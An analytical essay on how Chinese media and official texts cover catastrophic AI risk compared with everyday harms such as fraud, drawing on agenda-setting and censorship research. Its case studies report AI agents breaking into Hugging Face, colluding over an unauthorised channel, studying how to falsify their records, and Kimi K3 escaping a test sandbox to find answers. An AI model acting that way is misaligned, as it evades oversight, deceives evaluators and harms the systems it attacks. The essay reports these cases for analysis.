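On the same day, the news site Phoenix carried *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm"), an article from the nationalist commentary site 观察者网. It covered an essay in which Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning the most advanced models. 观察者网 began the article by saying that while the world was still talking about whether AI would replace typists, programmers and illustrators, one of the people building the technology was warning all of humanity.

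南风窗 returned to the subject on 17 September with a long article on Tencent News, one of China's biggest news platforms. In *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* ("Pulling the Plug Won't Help: AI Scares Off Engineers"), 笛苇 (Di Wei, 2026) profiled Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had accused AI companies of gambling with everybody's lives in a resignation post that drew 170 million views. Di Wei also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. The article discussed extinction about as bluntly as any Western newspaper does.

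In September, editors published extinction warnings at length and on large platforms, but they were reporting an argument among Americans about American companies. In October, the science writer Fang Shimin claimed in a Substack essay, *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* (2026), that China has no debate about extinction and could not allow one. Fang blamed commercial greed and a patriotic wish to beat the United States. The September articles show that Fang's claim is too strong, though it is closer to the truth about debate over whether China's own laboratories should slow down.

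In October, Hu Naying discussed the escapes in more technical terms. Hu works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. In 新华网's *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A Warning on AI Overstepping"), which first appeared in a Xinhua newspaper, Hu reported that in CAICT's own tests some advanced models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu warned that such behaviour could spread to finance, energy and factories, and proposed isolated networks, minimal permissions and human approval for sensitive operations. Hu also wrote that the incidents did not prove AI was generally out of control or had a will of its own. The article falls between everyday harm and catastrophe because it treats models that disobey as a serious present danger but makes no claim about human survival.

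### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) went further in *Qiushi* on 16 November, writing in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") that AI might threaten human survival.

"Qing Yuan" appears without a job or institution, whereas Hu Naying's article ends with Hu's post. Party publications often use pen names for pieces by their staff or by writing groups. *People's Daily*, for example, signs many of its commentaries on foreign affairs "Zhong Sheng". The byline therefore suggests that the text came from the journal's own circle, but it doesn't show who wrote the text or how senior the approving official was. Pieces signed with such pen names usually have more institutional weight than a professor's guest essay and less than an editorial or a leader's speech.

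The sentence on survival comes at the end of a paragraph about dangers that cross borders. Qing Yuan begins with deepfakes, biased algorithms, and criminals who used AI in 2026 to fake politicians' voices and alter historical footage. Qing Yuan then warns of attacks on infrastructure, citing AI-assisted intrusions into water and power systems in several cities. In war, automated command systems leave officers less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan comes to loss of control last, calling it "more alarming still", and says advanced models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even endanger human survival.

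This order makes catastrophe look like an extension of familiar harms. A reader who accepts that a fake recording can stir up several countries at once has already accepted the paragraph's main point, that no state can handle such dangers alone. But the argument is weak when it moves to the last case, because there the AI has goals of its own, while in the first three people misuse AI or trust it too much. Better police work against forgers would not stop an AI with its own goals.

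Qing Yuan's remedies fit the familiar dangers better than the danger of AI escaping control. The essay proposes shared tools for detecting deepfakes and tracing software flaws, safety tests, emergency response, room for industry to experiment, and computing power and training for poorer countries. It also repeats Xi's sentence on human control. Because rival governments distrust each other, it recommends starting with uncontroversial projects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. These projects might build trust, but they would not show whether a model deceives the people who supervise it. Qing Yuan also criticises countries that restrict technology exports in the name of security, an obvious reference to the United States.

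*Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version of the essay on 27 November. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?") repeats the essay's account of the dangers almost word for word but leaves out the remedies, linking to the full text instead. The editors cut more than half of the essay but kept the sentence on human survival. They could easily have dropped it if anyone senior had objected to it in the meantime. The website credits Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming with planning the short version. They had also edited the July commentary on blame, so a small group of editors interested in the subject could account for part of *Qiushi*'s output on it.

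### How readers took the essay

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post by Jacques Thibodeau on the web forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau also gives a more cautious reading, in which the essay states the journal's own view and does not announce a change of policy. The essay does not call for slower development.

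Comparing the essay with Xi's speech supports the cautious reading. The essay's main sentence on keeping AI under human control matches official wording from the summer, but its warning about human survival is not among the words it quotes from Xi. On this evidence, *Qiushi* described a more serious danger than Xi had, then recommended measures he had already approved. The essay still matters for what Chinese editors can print, because an editor who wants to write about extinction can now cite the Party's theory journal instead of an American engineer.

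Thibodeau reports that some Chinese readers took 智能爆发 loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. On that reading, the essay could simply be about a period of rapid progress. In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term for AI that improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. The context favours the technical sense. Qing Yuan writes earlier that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and version 3.0 of the Framework had mentioned "recursive" self-improvement by AI two months before the essay.

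The essay may also have been meant for Washington, but its date is weak evidence of that. It came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. An essay on why no country can manage these dangers alone would have suited that meeting. But *Qiushi* appears twice a month and had covered the subject in July, so the essay would also have fitted its ordinary schedule.

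### What executives and scientists have said

Chinese executives have spoken about AI risk much less dramatically than their American counterparts. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies were debating. He said developers in China might need to "speed up their pace" before they could feel it too (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Xu thus accepted that the danger may be real and treated it as a reason to go faster. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, put his name to a more direct warning, a technical paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially "untrustworthy". This is much milder than a warning of extinction, and few people outside the field read technical papers.

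Other companies discuss self-improving AI mainly as a goal. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist described self-improvement as "a very plain idea", Thibodeau (jacquesthibs) reports. Thibodeau's impression is that many Chinese companies now expect AI to match human abilities but not far exceed them. If that is right, they may not mention extinction because they sincerely see little reason to fear that AI will overpower people.

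Senior scientists have been more willing to issue warnings. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, met foreign colleagues in London in April 2026 and signed a joint statement on AI-driven attacks. They warned that within a year, groups with limited skills could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The institute, which Zhang founded at Tsinghua University, published its notice more than five weeks after the meeting. The statement also covers the misuse of biology, so it is about catastrophe, but the danger it describes comes from people using AI rather than from AI escaping control.

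Academics also use the vocabulary of superintelligence when they write for one another. At the Shanghai conference in July, 杨庆峰 (Yang Qingfeng) and colleagues (2026) presented a Fudan University report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"). Its expert advisers included people from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a government standards institute.

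### Officials, diplomats or the public?

The Framework is written for people who set and follow standards, and the evidence suggests that they are mainly in China. Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be aimed mainly at Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers. China released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the United Nations General Assembly met the following week. Standards based on the first version had already taken effect. Thorbecke thinks that version 3.0 was "clearly aimed for Western audiences" because it also came out in English, but both earlier versions had official English translations too, and TC260 again released it during the cybersecurity week.

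Most of the public heard a milder account of version 3.0. The official announcement, which Xinhua's website republished as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), is three paragraphs long and mentions neither loss of control nor catastrophic risk. On *News 1+1*, Wen Yuheng told viewers that the new version paid more attention to AI agents because their actions online can now affect the physical world. Wen also discussed how to balance safety with innovation. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) also presented the document to foreign readers as a response to agents. This coverage was accurate, since agents take up a large part of version 3.0, but a viewer could easily have missed that the document also discusses whether AI will escape human control.

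Xi's speech had the widest reach of the official texts. He was addressing both foreign delegations and the Chinese public, and state media repeated his questions for months. *Qiushi* is read mostly by officials and others who need to know the Party's current thinking, and the short version of the essay appeared on the journal's website.

The popular September stories in 南风窗, 观察者网 and the *Global Times* drew their warnings from American researchers and companies, not from any of these documents, and appeared two months before *Qiushi* wrote about human survival. In the week that version 3.0 came out, someone in China who read the news on a phone could have read several thousand words about an Englishman who left Anthropic because he feared for humanity, but would probably have heard of the Chinese government's own document, if at all, as a set of guidelines for AI agents.

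## Does attention to everyday harm push catastrophic risk out?

Suppose a Chinese news app publishes 90 stories in a month about AI fraud and other everyday harms, and 10 about catastrophe. The attention to everyday harms may be reducing attention to catastrophe, an effect called crowding out, because editors have limited space or readers can only worry about so much. These counts alone aren't evidence of crowding out, since the app might run the same 10 stories about catastrophe in a month with no fraud to report.

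### Three ways to get the same gap

Displacement means that attention to everyday harm uses up something that attention to catastrophic risk also requires. This could be space on a page, the time people have for news, or their capacity to worry.

If the two patterns have a common cause, the same filter favours stories about everyday harm and holds back stories about catastrophe. For example, an editor may expect trouble over an article on extinction but not over a police notice about fraud. Fraud stories would then be common and extinction stories rare, without either affecting the other.

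If the two kinds of coverage are independent, Chinese media would rarely cover catastrophic risk even if they paid less attention to everyday harm. Newspapers report events, and fraud has new victims every day, while no AI system has yet caused human extinction.

A fall in fraud coverage would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose police arrest the largest gangs and fraud stories halve, while censorship, platforms and AI itself stay the same. If fraud stories had been displacing stories about catastrophic risk, editors would publish more about catastrophic risk. If a filter was the common cause of heavy fraud coverage and light coverage of catastrophic risk, editors would fill the gap with other topics the filter favours, such as rumours or new gadgets, and coverage of catastrophic risk would stay the same. It would also stay the same if the two kinds of coverage were independent,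 so a different event is needed to distinguish independence from a common cause.

| The only change | Catastrophe stories under displacement | Under a common cause | Under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police jail fraud gangs, and fraud stories halve | Increase | No change | No change |
| Officials relax the rules on writing about catastrophe | Little change while other stories fill the space | Increase | Little change |
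| An AI system escapes control | Increase only if other stories make way | Increase only if the filter lets the story through | Increase |

The reason for a fall in fraud stories also matters. If they fell because officials had told newspapers to write less about the dangers of AI, stories about catastrophic AI risk would probably fall too.

The predictions also concern numbers of stories, not shares, because a fall in fraud stories can raise catastrophe's share without a single extra article.

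July 2026 was a poor natural test because two of the changes in the table came close together. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Xi Jinping spoke publicly about AI and loss of control. More coverage of the subject afterwards could equally be explained by a relaxed filter or by newspapers following events.

Westerners debate the reverse claim, that talk of extinction feeds AI hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction.

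### Do stories compete for space?

Zhu (1992) argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that one issue can gain attention only if another loses it, because news outlets have limited space and audiences have limited time. An American network's evening news fit 12 to 15 stories into 22 minutes, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually carried eight. Cable channels had added hours of news, but viewers did not have more time to watch it.

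Zhu tested this on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. The test compared the number of stories on the *Times*'s front page and three networks with polls on the most important problem facing the country. For two issues, A and B, the model is roughly:

change in concern about A = b × (stories about A × people concerned about B) − c × (stories about B × people concerned about A)

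Stories about A shift people's worry from B to A, and stories about B do the reverse. The numbers b and c measure the strength of each effect.

Deficit news drew people away from worrying about the war, and vice versa. But news about either issue made people more worried about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about damage to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, though two of those four were not statistically significant. Polls of this kind often let people name only one or two problems, which guarantees some competition. Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022) wrote in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* that it was still unsettled whether public issues mainly compete or cooperate.

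If A is AI catastrophe and B is AI fraud, the equation implies that fraud stories displace little concern about catastrophe when hardly anybody names it as a main worry, because there are few people whose attention they could draw away. Displacement therefore cannot easily explain why concern about catastrophe never grew, though it could shrink a concern that was already large. Growth would depend mostly on how many stories about catastrophe editors publish.

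Fraud stories could reduce the number of stories about catastrophic risk by taking up space, but the effect is probably small. In the 27-country collection of English-language news, 2.8 percent of AI articles mentioned existential risk. If a Chinese site replaced 100 fraud stories with other AI stories, and about the same proportion mentioned existential risk, that would add only about three. The effect would be large only if editors had many stories about catastrophic risk that they lacked space to publish. Chinese newspapers can also make room quickly, as they did for COVID-19 in early 2020.

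Space is much scarcer at the top of a platform. Weibo's Hot Search List ranks about 50 trending hashtags, so each new one displaces another. For *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, Cui and Kertész (2022) recorded the list every five minutes between May and September 2020. Almost no new hashtags appeared between midnight and 7 a.m., a much sharper drop than users' habits would produce. Some hashtags also stayed fixed at one of four ranks, probably because Weibo had intervened, and topics in international politics were unusually common at three of those ranks.

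A hashtag about fraud can take a place on Weibo's trending list that might have gone to one about AI escaping control, but Weibo also influences which hashtags appear there. The regulator can intervene too, and suspended the list for a week in June 2020. If a hashtag about loss of control never reaches the list, an outsider cannot tell whether other hashtags were more popular or whether Weibo or the regulator kept it off.

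Subjects can also compete for attention within a single story. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park studied Twitter, blogs and online news for four months after the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. They found that attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government. By analogy, a story about AI fraud that focuses on the swindler may leave less room for questions about the company that released the software, even if it doesn't reduce coverage of extinction risk.

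### Do people run out of worry?

The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Researchers first used it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The COVID-19 pandemic later let them test it, because people almost everywhere had a huge new worry at once.

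*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent to 0.064 percent.

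Two other studies are good evidence that attention is limited, but neither measured worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) found fewer climate tweets when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, and described the result as consistent with the finite pool of worry hypothesis. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that the sharing of climate content on Facebook in the United States fell by 80 percent in spring 2020.

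*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) covered China, Italy and the United States. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The supplement to an earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, gives some results for China alone. Among 3,806 respondents in China, those who worried more about COVID-19 also supported climate policies more strongly, though the link was weaker than in the other two countries. This could be partly because some people worry about everything.

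The supplement also shows that in weeks with more attention to COVID-19, news and social media gave less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment. A pandemic plainly threatens jobs, so a story about one leads easily to a story about the other. AI fraud might therefore increase or reduce coverage of catastrophic risk, depending on whether editors and readers see a connection, which is the question behind frame bridging.

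A study in Nanjing gives displacement more support. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of 508 adults from 2018 and 2019 with one of 500 adults from 2022. Respondents in 2022 saw air pollution as less dangerous to their health. The air had become cleaner and trust in the government's ability to control pollution had risen, but neither change explained the decline. In 12,985 Weibo posts from the city, attention to COVID-19 surged in early 2020, while attention to air pollution gradually fell over the next two years.

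The two Nanjing surveys questioned different people, the earlier one face to face and the later one online, so Liu and colleagues did not treat the difference between the results as strict proof of cause and effect. The displacement would also have to run in the opposite direction for AI. In Nanjing, a sudden, deadly threat may have displaced a familiar everyday one, whereas AI fraud would have to displace a danger that most people have never experienced.

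European surveys come closer to that situation. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analysed surveys from 31 countries from 2012 to 2019 with equations that ecologists use for species that compete or feed on one another. More worry about the economy often reduced worry about the environment, while more worry about the environment often increased worry about the economy. Sotis suggests a "pyramid of worries", with the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top, where other worries reduce it. If the pyramid also applies to AI, worry about lost jobs could reduce worry about extinction without the reverse being true.

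### Experiments with AI headlines

The best experiments on AI tested only whether attention to extinction risk pushes out concern about everyday harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

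Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each harm, how likely the harm was and how great its impact would be, though not every experiment asked all three questions. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points.

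There was some sign of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the study's many hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

The studies give good reason to doubt that a few stories about extinction make Americans or Britons worry less about bias and lost jobs. They do not show that stories about lost jobs leave concern about extinction intact, and the European pyramid is a reason not to assume that they do. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read about immediate harms, but their article focuses on the effects of headlines about existential risk. They have published their data, so another researcher could check the reverse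 effect without running a new experiment.

Participants in the experiments also saw five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from following the news for years, and none of the samples came from China. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. Readers can worry about two dangers at once, but space at the top of a page is limited, so editors may have to choose between them.

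No published experiment or time-series study seems to test whether news of everyday AI harm reduces Chinese audiences' concern about AI catastrophe or Chinese media's coverage of it. The closest is an April 2026 experiment with 635 Chinese adults, which Meijuan Zhang (2026) describes in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. It varied whether an AI risk was visible and whether the information came from AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. It measured fear of AI and trust in AI and science, so it shows how people respond to different sources but not whether concern about one danger reduces concern about another.

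The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* found that students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, as the least likely of the possible causes of human extinction. Perhaps Chinese media write little about AI catastrophe because educated readers find it implausible. But the students may equally find it implausible because they have seldom read about it, so the survey isn't evidence that attention to catastrophic risk is independent of attention to everyday harm.

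Attention to everyday harm probably does affect whether stories about catastrophic risk reach the top of a page or a trending list. But it is a weak explanation for the whole gap in coverage, because people's capacity for worry has mostly proved less limited than their attention, and because little of the space freed by running fewer fraud stories would go to catastrophic risk. It is more plausible that the same cause shapes both kinds of coverage, or that the two are unrelated, and present evidence cannot show which.

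### Five kinds of story

If a filter does exist, it does not favour every kind of everyday harm. Censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines, *The New York Times* reported in *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*. Explanations for the gap therefore have to fit narrower kinds of story:

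- AI fraud, such as a call from a swindler who has cloned a grandson's voice.
- AI rumours, such as a generated picture of a flood that never happened.
- AI job loss, such as taxi drivers who lose their passengers to driverless cars.
- Loss of control by a foreign model, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.
- Loss of control by a Chinese model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which evaded a British test environment in August.

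The incidents with OpenAI's models and Kimi K3 were far less serious than an AI that nobody can stop, but they gave reporters real events to cover. They also involved similar dangers from American and Chinese models. If fraud stories simply used up the space, or if readers found the whole subject too remote, Chinese media should neglect both countries' incidents about equally, allowing for how serious each was. If they cover the American escapes at length and pass over the Chinese one, the explanation must depend partly on who would be blamed.

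## Is it safer to blame criminals and platforms?

When a scammer clones a voice, a Chinese newspaper can name the culprit, quote the police who caught him and tell readers how to protect themselves. Nobody with power over the newspaper will object. If a Beijing company's AI model slips out of a test, the possible culprits include the company, the regulator that accepted its filing and a government that wants China to lead the world in AI. Perhaps editors notice the difference and choose the safer story. The argument runs as follows:

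1. Editors avoid stories that put the central government at fault.
2. Stories about AI fraud and rumours have a culprit whom the government also condemns.
3. A story about a Chinese AI system out of control reflects badly on national strategy and on "national champions", the companies that the government holds up as proof of the country's progress.
4. Editors therefore run the fraud and rumour stories and leave the others alone.

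If this is right, Chinese media should write freely about foreign AI that escapes control, but cautiously about everyday harms caused by a national champion. The second prediction fits the *New York Times* report on deleted posts about self-driving cars.

### What censors delete and what editors avoid

The best-known study of Chinese censorship contradicts a simple version of the first premise. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which had disappeared. They found that even "vitriolic" criticism of the state and its leaders was no more likely to disappear than other posts. Censors mainly deleted posts about events that could lead to collective action, such as protests.

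The researchers compared the share of posts that censors deleted during sudden surges of posts about an event with the share they deleted at other times. On average, the share deleted rose by 27 percentage points for events with potential for collective action, but fell by 1 point for policies and 4 points for other news, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. During the collective-action events, censors removed about 80 percent of posts, whether the posts attacked or supported the government.

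If censors cared only about collective action, they would worry more about a post on lost jobs than one on an AI that might kill everyone in ten years. Taxi drivers who lose their passengers to driverless cars live in the same city, know one another and can block a road, while people who fear extinction have no obvious place to gather. The blame argument therefore works better for fraud than for unemployment, where the culprit may be an employer or a government policy.

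But King and colleagues studied what happened to users' posts after publication, while an editor decides before publication and risks losing a job and a licence. They also found that censors heavily deleted criticism of censors. This exception could cover complaints about how the CAC handles AI models.

Editors may also face a different rule. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, contrasts the collective-action account with Tai (2014), who concluded from secret orders to the media that the Party tends to ban news that "directly threatens the legitimacy of the regime". News of a model escaping from a private company's laboratory would not obviously pose that threat, but it would if readers concluded that the government had known of the danger and pushed ahead anyway.

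A leaked order about AI would be more direct evidence than either study. If the Propaganda Department had told newspapers to ignore an escaped Chinese model, that would largely explain their silence. The lack of such a leak would prove much less, because officials can give orders by telephone, only some orders become public, and an editor who already knows what will annoy the department does not need one. Even a leaked order would have to be specific. "Use only Xinhua's report" might reflect concern about accuracy or a wish to control every sensitive subject, and editors receive such instructions on subjects unrelated to AI.

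### Why a government might want some bad news

Chinese newspapers publish stories about wrongdoing by officials and companies. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen offered an explanation in *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014). In his model, the central government cannot see everything its local officials do, so journalists who expose corruption help the government discipline them. But too many reports could convince citizens that misrule is widespread and that others are angry enough to join a revolt.

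A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the government can get most of the benefit of press scrutiny without risking a revolt. Suppose local officials cause 20 serious scandals in a calm year and 60 in a tense one, and people will revolt only if they know the year is tense. A free press would publish all 60 and set off the revolt. A complete ban would keep the peace, but officials could steal without fear of exposure. If the government allows 20 reports every year, readers cannot tell which kind of year it is. The press still exposes every scandal in a calm year and a third of them in a tense one, when censors cut the other 40, so officials have some reason to behave.

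AI companies could be in the same position as the local officials. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that Thorbecke cites, and regulators cannot watch all of them closely. A newspaper that catches one company being careless therefore helps the regulators. On this reasoning, the government would probably tolerate a story about a single escaped model, but become less tolerant as similar stories accumulated and suggested a fault in the whole industry. That would be bad for safety, because the public would hear less about the problem as it became more widespread.

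Maria Repnikova's *Media Politics in China* (2017) describes how journalists work within such limits, drawing on interviews with journalists and officials and on coverage of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and of coal-mine accidents. Critical journalists mostly criticised local failures, avoided criticising the top leadership and suggested improvements. They presented themselves as helping the central government to govern better. The limits were vague and changed often, so journalists tested them cautiously, which Repnikova calls "guarded improvisation". Much of this research dates from before or soon after Xi Jinping took power, and the room for critical reporting has since shrunk.

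Repnikova's account suggests that journalists seldom have to choose between blaming the central state and blaming a criminal, because they can also blame a company, a local office or a badly written rule, then recommend a remedy that the central government could adopt. They can easily write about an AI escape this way if the remedy is better testing, but it is much harder if the article concludes that Chinese companies should stop building such systems.

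### Who takes the blame for OpenAI's agents?

The culprit in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from an American company. Xinhua's first report had 失控 ("out of control") in the headline, but its San Francisco correspondent, Wu Xiaoling, wrote it in neutral language and relied mostly on the two companies' statements. Wu did include a detail flattering to China, explaining that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because American models could not tell people responding to the attack from the attackers.

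Two days later, on 24 July, *Qiushi*'s website published the commentary whose title asks who should take the blame for AI that may run out of control. The byline, Zhong Yan (钟言), may be a pen name, like Qing Yuan. "What humanity has long worried about has finally happened", Zhong began, then compared OpenAI's models to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Somebody had confessed within days, but the offenders were AI models rather than people.

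Zhong sided with those who call the risk real. The commentary used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which uses up the Earth to do it, to show that a system can do terrible damage without malice. It quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of AI, who had told a Shanghai audience in 2025 that the chance of AI completely escaping control was 10 to 20 percent. It also included a sceptic, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks that people project their own behaviour onto machines.

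Zhong answered the question in the title near the end of the commentary, writing that Europe regulates AI so strictly that it discourages innovation, while the United States lets the market lead and pays little attention to safety. Zhong thought the American approach was "very likely" to send AI off the rails, and gave OpenAI's escaped agents as an example. Zhong named no Chinese laboratory, but asked the world's leading AI companies to be careful and install guardrails, and rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI.

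The evidence for blaming American policy is weak. By Zhong's own account, researchers had lowered the models' safety restrictions for the test, and the models pursued a narrow goal too single-mindedly. A laboratory in Beijing could make both mistakes without a market-led policy. In Entman's terms, Zhong's frame resembles the version of the fraud story that blames the whole system. But the system Zhong blames is foreign, so a Chinese editor could reprint the argument without implying anything about Chinese regulators.

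Other Party media did not follow this line on American policy. On 27 August, 吴晓凌 (Wu Xiaoling, 2026) reported for Xinhua, in *调查：OpenAI约700个智能体入侵“抱抱脸”*, that investigators had found about 1,200 agents communicating through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two days later, Zhang Jiaxin covered the same findings in *Science and Technology Daily* and called them a warning for AI development in general. Zhang reported that the agents had studied how to falsify their own records, and pointed out that safeguards designed for single models do not stop many models from working together. People's Daily Online republished the piece the same day.

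Party media thus carried reports for more than a month about AI that had defied its makers. Reporters could cover the subject safely without attacking the United States, because OpenAI had already admitted what happened and no Chinese institution was at fault. Later, on 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American systems could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported.

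### How Chinese media treated Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to a national champion. Xinhua announced its release on the eve of the July conference in Shanghai. *新突破 中国企业发布全球最大规模的开源模型Kimi K3*, from 新华社 (Xinhua, 2026), called it the world's largest open model and a new step for China's AI. On 22 July, the day the first report on OpenAI's escape appeared, the agency published a second admiring feature, in which a Moonshot executive denied that K3 was a copy of an existing model and described Chinese open models as an example of people-centred development.

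K3 had also become the subject of a diplomatic quarrel. Deutsche Welle's Chinese service reported on 27 July that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of secretly copying one of Anthropic's models, and that Beijing had made a similar accusation against American companies and threatened countermeasures. An editor who criticised K3 in August could easily appear to side with Washington.

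The incident was minor. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported on 7 August that, according to the American security company Frontier Security, K3 had got out of a British government test environment. Frontier, not the British institute, ran the test. It used free software from the institute, and K3 found a way to a public website where it could look up the answers. The institute called Frontier's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said the company had set up the software wrongly. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings.

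Chinese technology media reported the incident within a day. 衡宇 (Heng Yu, 2026) wrote *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* ("Kimi K3 Loses Control Too… Star-Pupil AI Escapes Sandbox Just to Find the Answers") for 量子位 (QbitAI), a popular AI outlet. Sina carried the article and QbitAI also posted it on Phoenix, so the word 失控 ("lose control") appeared in a headline about a leading Chinese model on two large portals. The article also quoted Frontier's chief executive, who said K3 lacked safeguards that other advanced models usually have.

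Heng wrote playfully that K3 had only lost control "a little", and used an emoticon to express relief that it had attacked nobody. Heng listed K3 after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and mentioned internet users who were exasperated with Google's Gemini for failing to keep up. Others suspected that AI companies were using escapes to advertise their models' abilities. Listing K3 with these models is partly a compliment, because it puts a Chinese model among the best in the world. A writer can therefore also present an escape as a sign of ability, although the third premise assumes that such a story embarrasses a national champion.

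On 11 August the commercial newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*National Business Daily*) published a longer and more defensive article, *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). The newspaper asked in the headline whether K3 had lost control or the test was flawed. The original headline added that Chinese models are far weaker at cyberattacks than American ones. But in the reporter's description of letters from American legislators, OpenAI's models were "out of control", and this was not posed as a question.

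The article still reported the criticism. Moonshot declined the reporter's request for comment, but she found that the company had warned in a technical report two weeks earlier that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may cheat to earn rewards. She also described British and American government tests in which K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one run out of ten. Wang Tiezhen, who used to work for Hugging Face, told her that K3 had shown no attacking behaviour but that auditors independent of AI companies should examine such models before they become more dangerous. This is the kind of constructive criticism Repnikova describes.

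The differences between the two cases make it hard to compare the coverage fairly:

| | OpenAI's models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside systems attacked | Hugging Face and at least one other organisation | None |
| Who disclosed the incident | Hugging Face and OpenAI | An American security company |
| Disagreement about the facts | Little | The British institute disputed who was at fault |
| Company's response | Published a full investigation | Declined to comment to 每日经济新闻 |
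| Party media | Repeated reports and a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website | No report turns up in simple news searches |
| Technology and commercial media | Prominent coverage | Prompt coverage, some joking and some defensive |

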